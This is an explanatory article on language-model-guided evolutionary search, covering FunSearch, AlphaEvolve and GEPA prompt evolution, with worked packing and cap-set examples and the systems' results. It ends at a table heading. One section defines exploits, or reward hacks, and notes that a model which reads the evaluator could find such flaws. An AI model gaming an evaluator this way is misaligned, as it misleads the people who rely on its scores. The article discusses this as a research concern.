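# Evolutionary search guided by language models, and the exploits it finds

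## Language models inside a search loop

Evolutionary search keeps a pool of attempted solutions to a problem, makes altered copies of them, scores the copies and retains the best. For decades the alterations were mostly random. Since 2022, researchers have used large language models to make the alterations. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, search for computer programs this way. A related family of systems, which includes GEPA, searches for better prompts, the written instructions given to a model.

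### A packing rule in three rounds

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must be put in a box of fixed capacity without knowing what comes next. The aim is to use as few boxes as possible. This was one of the first problems on which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) tried FunSearch, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Only one small function varies during the search. It takes an item and the free space in a box, and returns a priority. Fixed code then puts the item into the box with the highest priority among those where it fits. In the version discussed here, a box holds 150 units and item sizes run from 20 to 100. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) later analysed this version in detail in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*. The score is the percentage by which the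 number of boxes used exceeds a theoretical minimum, so lower is better.

The three rounds below condense a search that actually began at the second rule and drew about a million samples from the model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured the percentages on a standard benchmark after the search ended.

In round one, the starting program returns a priority of 0 for every box. Ties go to the earliest box, so the result is an old rule called "first fit", which uses 6.42% too many boxes. The model reads this code and its score, then edits the code to give a box higher priority the less space the item would leave in it. This is another old rule, called "best fit". It lowers the excess to 5.81%, so the loop keeps it.

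In round two, the model is given best fit and proposes the reverse rule, which puts each item in the roomiest box to avoid crowding any box too early. An empty box is always available and always the roomiest, so every item gets its own box. This version uses 120 boxes for 120 items, where best fit needs about 50, so the loop drops it.

In round three the model goes back to best fit and adds a condition:

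```
def priority(item, space_left):
    gap = space_left - item
    if gap <= 7:
        return 8 - gap    # tight fit: take it, tightest first
    if gap <= 21:
        return 0          # a gap that will probably stay empty: avoid
    return 0.5            # plenty of room left: acceptable
```

When an item of size 60 arrives and two open boxes have 75 and 100 units free, best fit chooses the first and leaves a gap of 15. No later item can fill that gap, because every item is at least 20. The new rule chooses the second box and leaves 40 units, which a later item can use. The new rule lowers the excess to 5.30%. Its advantage is much larger on the benchmark set with the most items, where its excess is 2.47%, compared with 4.94% for best fit.

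The program FunSearch produced is a list of eleven if-then branches. The short version above follows a simplification by Herrmann and Pallez, who found that it used the same number of boxes as the original on 68.8% of their test instances and differed by one box on the rest.

### The loop and its parts

Each round runs the same five steps:

```
parents   = archive.sample()
prompt    = build_prompt(parents)
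candidate = proposer.generate(prompt)
score     = evaluator.run(candidate)
archive.add(candidate, score)
```

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) prints almost the same lines for its own system, plus a step that applies the model's edit to the parent program. A *candidate* is one program or prompt that the search has produced and can score. The *proposer* is the language model that writes candidates, usually after reading earlier ones and their scores. The *evaluator* assigns the scores. Here it is code that packs the items and counts boxes, but in other systems it is a set of test questions or a second model. The *archive* stores the candidates worth keeping and supplies parents for new proposals. The *selection loop* is the outer procedure that decides what stays in the archive and what the proposer sees again. A *lineage* is a candidate together with the chain of earlier candidates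 it came from. The packing rule's lineage runs from first fit through best fit to the conditional rule, and no candidate from round two has descendants.

A person supplies the evaluator and the starting program, and the search can then run unattended. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use a *frozen model* as the proposer, meaning that its weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change during the search. Any progress is therefore stored in the archive and reaches the model only through the prompt.

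The evaluator also needs test instances to run candidates on. FunSearch scored its packing rules on 20 randomly generated instances, and the researchers tried the best rule on the benchmark sets only after the search. A test on data that the search never used for scoring is a *held-out test*. How much the held-out data differ from the scoring data matters a good deal, as the later history of these packing rules shows.

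### From random mutation to code-writing models

The direct ancestor of these systems is genetic programming, which applies evolutionary search to computer programs. Traditionally, each program is a tree of operations. The system swaps branches between two successful trees or replaces part of one with a random piece, and a fitness function (the evaluator) determines which offspring are likely to survive. A human expert first has to choose which variables describe the state of the problem, which functions may combine them, and what framework the evolved rule will run in (Burke, Hyde and colleagues, *Exploring Hyper-heuristic Methodologies with Genetic Programming*). *Evolving bin packing heuristics with genetic programming* (Burke, Hyde and Kendall, 2006) applied this method to bin packing seventeen years before FunSearch.

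Random edits work poorly on program code. A small change to a line of code often breaks the program, whereas a small change to a number in a neural network usually changes its behaviour only a little. Many improvements to code also need several changes at once. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) compared a random mutation operator with a language model. They took a correct function that reports whether four bits add up to an odd number and introduced up to five bugs: four misnamed variables, then a division by three instead of two. The operator and the model each got many independent attempts to repair the function in a single edit. The random operator's success rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs, as expected when every correction has to occur by chance in the same edit. With all five bugs, it produced no working program in 100,000 trials.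 The model could repair all five, and its success rate barely changed as misnamed variables were added, dropping only when the division error was included.

The model in that test had only 300 million parameters and was trained on GitHub commits, each of which pairs a code edit with a message describing it. It received the message "Fixed bugs" and could read the comment explaining the function's purpose, neither of which a random operator can use. Lehman and colleagues also acknowledge that genetic programming has more sophisticated operators than the one they tested. The size of the gap is therefore specific to this setup, but the reason for it is general. The model had seen how people change code, so it could make several related changes together.

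The researchers then used the model in a full search for two-dimensional walking robots made of masses and springs. A short Python program described each robot, and its score was the distance it covered in simulation. An existing algorithm, MAP-Elites, kept the archive as a grid of 1,728 cells, with 12 steps each for height, width and mass. The loop picks an occupied cell at random, has the model edit the program in it, and simulates the result. The new robot takes the cell that matches its own height, width and mass if that cell is empty or if it walks farther than the current occupant. Otherwise the loop discards it. Because a robot competes only with others of similar build, a mediocre tall design can stay in the archive long enough to become the parent of a good one. Starting from a handful of hand-written robots, with about a million evaluations per run, the search produced hundreds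 of thousands of working programs in a domain the model had never seen in training. The researchers then retrained the model on the edits the loop had accepted, and its proposals improved.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues, who developed FunSearch, credit this work as the first to show that a language model coupled to an automatic score can drive a self-improvement loop. In the months between this work and FunSearch, other groups used similar loops to design neural networks, and Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly (2024), in *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model*, soon rebuilt all the genetic-programming operators around prompts. Unlike the earlier work, FunSearch did not retrain its model. It used an off-the-shelf one and applied the method to open mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025 and extended the method from single functions to whole files of code.

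Newer systems change the third step by letting the proposer do some of the trial and error itself. AlphaEvolve's model writes an edit in response to a prompt and cannot test it before submitting it. Lecture notes from the University of Virginia contrast this with AVO, a system NVIDIA published in March 2026 that replaces the single model call with a complete coding agent. Before submitting a candidate, the agent can read documentation, run the evaluator several times, diagnose a failure and start again. *AlgoEvo* (2026) drops the fixed cycle and lets the agent decide when to inspect, edit or evaluate.

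### Thought out by one process, kept by another

*Planning* means choosing an action by working out its likely results before trying it. For example, a programmer is planning when they change a packing rule because they have reasoned that gaps under 20 units will stay empty. *Selection* means trying many variants and keeping those that score well, regardless of why. Genetic programming with random mutation is close to pure selection. A search that uses a language model combines the two, since the model can reason about an edit before writing it, and the loop then keeps or discards the edit based only on its score.

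It is uncertain how much reasoning went into the early results. Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought that their model made little use of the problem's context, and described it as "a source of diverse (syntactically correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas". The evolved packing program supports their view. Five of its eleven branches can never affect where an item goes, because some other box always has a higher priority. Although FunSearch slightly favored shorter programs as parents, these branches survived because they did not increase the number of boxes used.

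FunSearch evolved a second rule for a different distribution of item sizes. Its last step subtracts from each box's priority the priority of the box next to it in the list, which has no evident connection to packing. Herrmann and Pallez could not work out from the code what the rule did, so they ran it item by item against a known rule. They found that it follows roughly the same principle as the first rule, which is to fill a box exactly or else leave a large space. They then wrote that principle as a rule with two adjustable numbers. Tuned to each distribution, it beat both evolved programs, by 0.71% and 0.12% on average, after a few minutes' work on a laptop. They concede that it helped to know beforehand that something better than best fit existed.

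Selection also fits a candidate to the particular test cases in the evaluator. The first rule loses to best fit on instances with fewer than about 90 items, but the search scored it only on instances of 120. In the FunSearch paper, the second rule used 0.68% excess boxes on instances of 5,000 items, compared with 3.98% for best fit. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) later compared ten packing rules on 6,064 instances from twelve datasets. Best fit came first overall and the first FunSearch rule came second, while the second FunSearch rule had the worst average on every dataset. The FunSearch paper's held-out tests could not reveal this weakness because their item sizes came from the same distribution as those in the search.

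These rules are narrow, but they do the intended task of packing items into boxes. An *exploit*, or reward hack, is a candidate that scores well through a flaw in the evaluator instead of by doing the intended task. If the box-counting code did not check capacity, a program that put every item into a single box would get a perfect score. (FunSearch's fixed code prevents this by offering only boxes with enough room.) It is not always clear whether a candidate is a narrow solution or an exploit. In the walking-robot experiment, one starting design led to some of the highest scores, but many of its descendants moved by chaotic dynamics that seemed to work only on the simulator's perfectly flat ground, and Lehman and colleagues left them out of the later stages.

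Exploits are much older than language models, and random mutation finds them too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising machine behaviour from across the field and argues that large pretrained models can "supercharge" the old failures. Its evidence is anecdotal, so it shows that such behaviour occurs but not how often.

Combining a language model with evolutionary search may also offset some of the faults of each. The evaluator catches bad reasoning, as it did in round two, and a model trained on human code tends to write programs like those people write, which may steer the search away from some of the bizarre solutions that random mutation finds. But a model that can read the evaluator, or guess how it works, might reason in one step to a flaw that random edits would need a million trials to find, and the selection loop would keep that exploit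 as readily as a real improvement. Which faults the combined system inherits from each is still unclear.

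## Evolving programs with FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

The FunSearch paper covers an applied problem, bin packing, and a long-standing question in pure mathematics, the cap set problem. Large cap sets are hard to find but easy to check, so the problem suits a method that depends on an automatic score.

### The cap set problem

The cap set problem concerns lists of n digits, where each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three different lists form a line if, in every position, their digits are all equal or all different. A *cap set* is a collection of lists that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one for a given n. For n = 2 there are nine lists, and 00, 01, 10 and 11 make a cap set of four. Adding any fifth list would complete a line. For example, 22 forms one with 00 and 11. When the FunSearch paper appeared, mathematicians knew the exact maximum only up to n = 6, where it is 112. For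 n = 8 there are 6,561 lists, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the size of the search space at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰.

As in bin packing, only a small priority function evolves. It takes one list and returns a number. Fixed code, known as the *skeleton*, then builds the cap set. In outline:

```
def solve(n):
    cap_set = []
    for v in highest_priority_first(all_lists(n)):
        if not completes_a_line(v, cap_set):
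            cap_set.append(v)
    return cap_set
```

The score is the number of lists in the result. Because the skeleton skips any list that would complete a line, even a poor priority function produces a valid cap set. The search started from a function that gives every list the same priority. If ties go to the list that comes first in numerical order, the skeleton keeps exactly the lists made only of 0s and 1s, 256 of them for n = 8.

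The skeleton can build any large cap set, provided the set's members have the highest priorities. The hard part is finding a short function that ranks them that way. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that a skeleton usually improved the results, because the model did not have to keep rewriting the routine parts of the program and risk breaking them.

### Prompts, islands and resets

To build a prompt, FunSearch draws two programs from the archive and puts the lower-scoring one first. It names them `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, then adds the first line of an empty function named `priority_v2`. A model trained on code tends to continue the pattern by writing what looks like the next version. Two examples worked better than one, and further examples added little. The model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained on a large amount of code. The researchers chose it for speed over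 quality. A typical run had 15 processes generating programs and 150 scoring them. FunSearch discards programs that crash, run too long or return something invalid.

A single pool of programs tends to fill up with variants of its best program, and the search stalls if no edit to that program helps. FunSearch therefore divides its archive into separate pools called *islands*, each of which begins with a copy of the starting program. Both parents in a prompt come from the same island, and the new program goes back to it. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This shifts computing time from unpromising programs to variations on better ones.

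Within an island, FunSearch groups together the programs that have identical scores on every test input. It first picks a group and then a program from that group, with a preference for shorter ones. A hundred programs that score identically thus count as one entry in the first draw. The probability of picking group i depends on its score s_i:

```
P(i) = exp(s_i / T) / (sum of exp(s_j / T) over all groups j)
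```

The temperature T controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If two groups score 10 and 8, the better one is about 2.7 times as likely to supply a parent at T = 2, and about 55 times as likely at T = 0.5. FunSearch lowers T steadily as an island gains programs and resets it to its starting value at regular intervals. Each island therefore alternates between trying weaker parents and concentrating on its best ones.

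### From 496 to 512

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists in eight dimensions. The previous record was 496, which came from combining cap sets of lower dimension in a complicated way. Only four of FunSearch's 140 runs reached 512.

The researchers could read the result because it was a program. The priority it gave a list depended partly on whether the same digit appeared in mirrored positions, such as the first and the last. They used this pattern to write out the cap set by hand as an explicit construction, and found that it shares some properties with the optimal set of 112 in six dimensions.

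Reading the code mattered even more for working out how fast the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions, n. Its size grows roughly like Cⁿ for some constant C, which mathematicians had shown lies between 2.2180 and 2.756. The researchers used FunSearch to look for *admissible sets*, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones, and an early success raised the lower bound to 2.2184. They then noticed that the program behind this result treated its twelve coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within any group left the admissible set unchanged. They restricted the search to sets with this kind of symmetry, which made the search space much smaller. This produced more than four fifths of the total gain, raising the bound to 2.2202.

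Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that FunSearch works best when the evaluator is fast, the score reflects partial progress, and a small part of the program can evolve separately from the rest. AlphaEvolve relaxes the conditions on evaluator speed and on isolating a small part of the program.

### What AlphaEvolve changed

Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems along these lines:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
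|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Programs sampled from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Proposer | Small model; larger ones gave no benefit | Frontier models; stronger ones help |
| Time to score a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many machines in parallel |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, results, instructions and background material |
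| Scores | One | One or several |

The user of AlphaEvolve supplies a working program and places special comments around the blocks of code that may change. Everything outside the blocks serves as the skeleton. The proposer describes each edit as a pair of passages, one to find in the parent program and one to put in its place. In an example from the white paper, the program trains an image classifier, and one of the proposed edits changes the method that adjusts the network's weights:

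```
SEARCH:   return optax.adam(learning_rate)
REPLACE:  return optax.adamw(learning_rate, weight_decay=1e-4)
```

This format lets the model change a few lines of a long file without copying out the rest. One response can contain several such pairs, so the model can make related changes in different places at once. For very short programs, the user can ask for a complete rewrite instead.

The prompt can also include equations, research papers and the output of earlier programs. In a separate step, the model generates some of the prompt's instructions and context, which AlphaEvolve stores in their own archive and evolves alongside the programs.

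The original AlphaEvolve used two models to propose programs. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and supplied most of the proposals, while the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ideas. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025) later reported that runs using only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that also used cheaper ones, and suggests that the weaker models may add variety. On one easy problem, many runs with the cheapest model beat the published record for a few dollars in model fees, but on a harder problem that model did not find the most elaborate constructions.

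Scoring one AlphaEvolve candidate can take around 100 hours of computing time, so users can arrange the tests in stages of increasing difficulty. A candidate that fails a small, quick test doesn't go on to the longer ones. The evaluator can also return several scores, such as speed and accuracy. Novikov and colleagues found that using several scores often improved results even when only one of them mattered, perhaps because programs that are good in different ways give the proposer more varied examples to work from. A separate model can grade qualities that are hard to compute, such as simplicity, and its grade can be used as another score or to discard the candidate.

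AlphaEvolve's archive draws on both islands and MAP-Elites, the method that kept the best walking robot of each build. For programs, the features that define the cells could be length and running time instead of a robot's height, width and mass. A fast, rough program and a slow, accurate one would then occupy different cells, and both would remain available as parents even if one scored much higher. Islands preserve variety by keeping populations apart, regardless of what their programs look like.

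### Constructions, search programs and general rules

A user can pose the same problem to AlphaEvolve in several ways. Suppose the task is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a four-sided loop. A traditional search starts with a random network and adds or removes one line at a time. An evolutionary search can also use the network itself, written out as data, as the candidate.

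FunSearch instead evolves a program that constructs the network. The best network for this problem, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, can be described in a short program, as can many optimal objects. The mediocre networks where a traditional search can get stuck often can't be, so searching among short programs may avoid many dead ends. However, FunSearch is slower, because one call to a language model takes far longer than adding a line to the network and checking the result.

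In *search mode*, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for good networks. The evaluator gives each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and the best network found so far, then scores the program by the best network it can reach from there. A single model call can therefore lead to a search through millions of networks with little computation. Programs that do well early in a run tend to search broadly, while later ones make fine adjustments to a network that is already good. The final record often comes from a chain of programs, so the last one may not show how to reach the record from scratch, but mathematicians can still study the network itself.

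In *generalizer mode*, the program must solve the problem for every size, and the evaluator averages its score over many sizes. Georgiev and colleagues used this mode to look for small Kakeya sets. In their version of the problem, coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime p, and a Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional construction that works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It has at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. The best earlier result had the same first two terms and an unspecified remainder of order p, so the gain was small, but the formula covers infinitely many cases. Another Google system, Deep Think, derived a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, put it in a form that a computer could check. The constructions in four and five dimensions were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers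 checked those proofs by hand.

In generalizer mode, the researchers sometimes had more success finding general rules when they showed AlphaEvolve earlier solutions only for small sizes.

They also found that advice from a subject expert almost always improved the results. One experiment concerned Nikodym sets, which are closely related to Kakeya sets. In a plane of q² points, where q is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew how to build a Nikodym set that leaves out about q^(3/2) points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve's sets left out only on the order of q log q points, which is far fewer when q is large. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, without saying how. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and it eventually matched the known result.

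In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve produced a promising but complicated Nikodym set. The researchers simplified the idea by hand into a construction better than both AlphaEvolve's and the best one in the literature. Terence Tao, one of the four researchers, wrote a separate paper about it.

### Mathematical records

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is in matrix multiplication. The standard way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the standard way.

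Every method of this kind corresponds to a way of writing a particular three-dimensional table of numbers as a sum of simple terms. Each term requires one multiplication, so the aim is to use as few terms as possible. Novikov and colleagues started AlphaEvolve with an ordinary numerical optimizer that searches for such sums. The evaluator ran each evolved optimizer from many random starting points on several matrix sizes. It recorded the smallest number of terms reached and how often the optimizer reached it. It also rounded the numbers in each solution to the nearest whole or half, so that a successful solution would be exact rather than approximate.

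The improved optimizer came from a series of 15 edits, which included adding random noise to help it leave dead ends and a gradually increasing penalty for values far from an integer or half-integer. The evolved optimizers beat the best known multiplication counts for 14 matrix sizes. For example, multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix went from 66 multiplications to 63, and a 4×5 by a 5×6 went from 93 to 90. For 3×3 and 5×5 matrices, they only matched the existing records of 23 and 93.

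AlphaEvolve used complex numbers to multiply 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. People had been trying to get below 49 for 56 years. An earlier AI system had reached 47, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, and other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications cannot be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. Repeated use makes such methods valuable, but the improvement there is slight. For large n×n matrices, the number of operations grows like n^2.792 with the new method, compared with n^2.807 with Strassen's.

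Other researchers soon improved the method but did not reduce the number of multiplications below 48. In June 2025, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) removed the need for complex numbers. Nine months later, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) gave a version with better numerical accuracy. The University of Lille's catalogue of matrix multiplication methods still lists 48 as the best known count. As of August 2026, Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* listed reaching 47 as an open challenge.

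Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. The gains varied widely. A bound in a problem posed by Paul Erdős fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924, while the side of the smallest hexagon known to hold a certain number of smaller ones fell from 4.000 to 3.942. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central one; the previous record was 592.

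Georgiev and colleagues extended the list to 67 problems in November 2025 and reported the failures too. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short of it in others. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours. By then, other work had surpassed some of the records from May, and the researchers expected more to be surpassed. They also thought that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of AlphaEvolve's gains. They think AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to look for. They do not recommend it for problems that need a deep new idea.

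The form of the score also affected what AlphaEvolve could find. One problem asks for an arrangement of cylinders that all touch each other. A natural score would be the number of touching pairs, but that number does not change when two cylinders move closer without touching. A score based on the distances between the cylinders does change, and it led to faster and better results.

AlphaEvolve builds examples and does not prove general statements, but an example can sometimes complete a proof. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes such a case for MAX-k-CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into k groups so that as many connections as possible run between different groups. No efficient method is likely to solve it exactly, so researchers try to prove how close an efficient method can come. Their proofs rely on small structures called gadgets, which people often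 design by hand. AlphaEvolve found gadgets far more complex than the known ones, and inserting them into existing proofs produced new theorems about networks of any size.

### Google's data centres

The most valuable practical result in the white paper came from a problem much like bin packing. Google's data centres assign each incoming job to a machine with enough free processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of one while it still has plenty of the other, the remainder goes to waste. An early version of AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for ranking the available machines. If c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory, the rule is:

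```
score = -(c + m + m/c + c/m)
```

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use the same fraction of the free processors and the free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 8 GB free scores −3, and one with 4 processors and 40 GB free scores −5.8. The job goes to the first machine, leaving 2 processors and 4 GB free. On the second, it would leave 2 processors and 36 GB, and much of that memory might never be used.

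Novikov and colleagues scored candidate rules in a simulator that replayed past workloads, then ran a held-out test on more recent workloads. After Google adopted the chosen rule across all its data centres, the rule recovered a measured average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score because the gain also appeared outside the simulator. The rule could do little damage if it was wrong, since it only ranks machines the existing scheduler has already found suitable.

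AlphaEvolve also sped up a key operation in the training of Gemini, Google's main language model, by an average of 23%, which shortened training by 1%. The researchers held out half of the cases they collected for this task as a test set. In a third project, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, but the company's standard design tools independently found the same improvement at a later stage.

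In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool in chip design at Google. It had also improved the rules that Google's Spanner database uses to reorganize stored data, which cut extra writing to storage by 20%. In work on electricity grids, a neural network had found a workable power flow in 14% of cases, and AlphaEvolve raised that share to over 88%.

### Open versions, a commercial service and teams of agents

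Several open-source systems followed the AlphaEvolve white paper. OpenEvolve reimplements AlphaEvolve's design, and Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve aims to find good programs with fewer model calls. Outside researchers can inspect and change every part of the loop in these systems.

Google offers AlphaEvolve as a cloud service. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview in December 2025, and the service opened to all customers on July 9, 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that the customer provides a starting program and an evaluator. The customer's computers request candidates from Google, run and score them, and return the scores. Google supplies the proposer and the selection loop, but the quality of the evaluator depends on the customer.

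The launch announcement includes accounts from sixteen organizations. The logistics company FM Logistic improved its warehouse routes by 10.4%. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after searching nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks. The retailer Coolblue reduced its forecasting error by over 5% in 200 iterations. These successes were chosen to promote a product, so they don't show how often the service fails to help. A team at Old Dominion University reported that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a 1990s formula for death rates in old age "with no prior knowledge of that literature", but a model trained on a large share of the world's published text may well have seen the formula.

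Customers can also use AlphaEvolve from within a coding agent, such as Google's Antigravity or Anthropic's Claude Code. The agent can then use the evolutionary search as one of its tools.

Google's newest systems are teams of agents. Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity's /teamwork*, published in November 2026, presents one that works with human experts on open problems in mathematics, chemistry and software. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026), published the same month, introduces one that designs programs for quantum computers. Sergey Shirobokov also helped develop AlphaEvolve.

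Quantum programs are hard to evaluate by running them, because ordinary computers can simulate only small or restricted examples. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026), agents instead prove that each program is correct and what resources it needs to run, in a language that lets a computer check the proofs. The agents also share what they learn through wikis and discuss ideas at organized "conferences", so they can build on each other's explanations as well as programs. The resulting programs improved on earlier ones by a factor of up to 290 in quantum arithmetic, 11 in simulations for fusion research and 1.4 in parallel search.

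## Evolving prompts

The loop behind FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also works when the candidate is a prompt. It needs a text that a model can rewrite and an evaluator that can score the result. The evaluator scores a prompt by giving it to a model with a set of test tasks, such as maths problems with known answers, and counting how many the model gets right.

A prompt's score depends on the model that reads it as well as on the wording, and small changes of wording can have large effects. In an extreme example, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran their prompt optimizer, GEPA, in reverse, looking for harmless additions that would lower a score. The original prompt told GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, to end its response in the format `### <final answer>`. The evolved prompt kept that instruction and surrounded it with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy on AIME 2025,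 a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition, fell from 76% to 10%, and most responses ended with the placeholder itself instead of an answer.

Prompt scores are also noisy. A packing rule uses the same number of boxes every time it runs on the same items, but a model can solve a problem once and fail it on the next attempt. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 30 problems and tries each once. Its score has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and a prompt that is really 5 points better than another will score lower than the weaker one roughly one time in three.

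### OPRO, EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder

Three systems from 2023 established the approach. One was OPRO, which Yang, Wang and colleagues described in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*. Its proposer reads a list of earlier prompts with their scores, sorted from worst to best, and a few sample tasks, then writes new prompts to add to the list. On a set of school maths problems, OPRO found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2% with Google's PaLM 2-L. The widely used "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8%, and "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored 49.4%.

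EvoPrompt, by Guo, Wang and colleagues, follows genetic programming more closely. It keeps a population of prompts and picks two parents, favouring those with high scores. A model then combines the two (crossover) and alters the result (mutation). In a second version, the model rewrites only the parts where two prompts differ.

Promptbreeder, by Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, also evolves the instructions for mutating prompts. Each prompt in the population has an instruction for rewriting it, and the model sometimes rewrites that instruction too. Two members of the population compete in each round, and an altered copy of the winner replaces the loser. A mutation instruction therefore survives only if it tends to produce good prompts. AlphaEvolve later evolved part of its own prompt in a similar way.

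None of the three shows the proposer how a task went wrong. Other methods soon did. The best known is GEPA, which appeared in July 2025.

### How GEPA works

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) is designed for systems that call a model several times, with a separate prompt for each call. Each call with its prompt is a *module*. In a system that answers questions from Wikipedia, for example, one module summarizes the results of a first search and another writes the query for a second search. The model's weights stay frozen, and a candidate is a full set of module prompts. A *rollout* is one complete run of the system on one task. Each round of the search has five steps:

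1. GEPA draws a parent from the archive and picks one of its modules, taking the modules in turn.
2. It runs the parent on a small batch of training tasks, three in the paper's experiments, and collects the transcripts, the scores and any written comments from the evaluator.
3. The proposer reads these together with the module's current prompt, works out what went wrong, and writes a new prompt for that module.
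4. GEPA runs the edited system on the same three tasks and discards it if the score has not improved.
5. If the score has improved, GEPA runs the new candidate on a separate validation set and adds it to the archive.

When the rollout budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the validation set. The small batch in step 4 is a crude test, but it saves many rollouts. The validation set for the Wikipedia questions has 300 tasks, so a proposal that fails on the batch uses six rollouts instead of more than 300.

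The module that writes the second query started with a one-line prompt: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The evolved prompt fills most of a page. It explains that the first search usually covers only one of the things the question asks about, and that the second query should look for what is still missing. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question concerns the wider region, the query should name the region.

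### Drawing parents from prompts that win somewhere

A search that always edits the prompt with the best average can get stuck. GEPA instead looks at the validation tasks one by one and draws parents from the prompts that have the top score on at least one of them. Suppose three prompts have these scores on four tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | **0.9** | **0.9** | **0.8** | 0.2 | 0.70 |
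| Prompt B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Prompt C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | **1.0** | 0.50 |

Prompt A leads on three tasks and prompt C on one, so GEPA picks A as the next parent with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4. It never picks prompt B, although B's average is well above C's, because B does nearly everything a little worse than A. C succeeds on task 4, where the other two fail, and an edit might combine what works there with A's strengths. When prompts tie for the lead, GEPA also removes any prompt that never scores higher than some other prompt and scores lower than it on at least one task.

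GEPA's rule for choosing parents resembles MAP-Elites, with tasks in place of robot builds. When scores are noisy, one lucky answer can keep a poor prompt among the parents. The rule still did best when Agrawal and colleagues compared three ways of choosing parents on four benchmarks, keeping everything else the same. It raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always editing the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the best four.

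GEPA has an optional form of crossover called Merge. If two lineages with a common ancestor have improved different modules, Merge builds a candidate with the better version of each. It raised the average by about one point with GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered it by more than two points with the open model Qwen3 8B.

### Results against GRPO and MIPROv2

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with two established methods. One was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a form of reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. The model attempts the same task several times, twelve here, and GRPO adjusts the weights to make attempts like those that beat the group's average more likely. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts for each benchmark.

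*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024), by Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, introduced another prompt optimizer, MIPROv2. It first drafts a set of instructions for each module and collects worked examples from successful runs. It then tries combinations of the two, using a statistical model of the scores so far to choose which to test next. GEPA had about the same number of rollouts as MIPROv2 on each benchmark.

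These are the scores on held-out tests with Qwen3 8B, in per cent:

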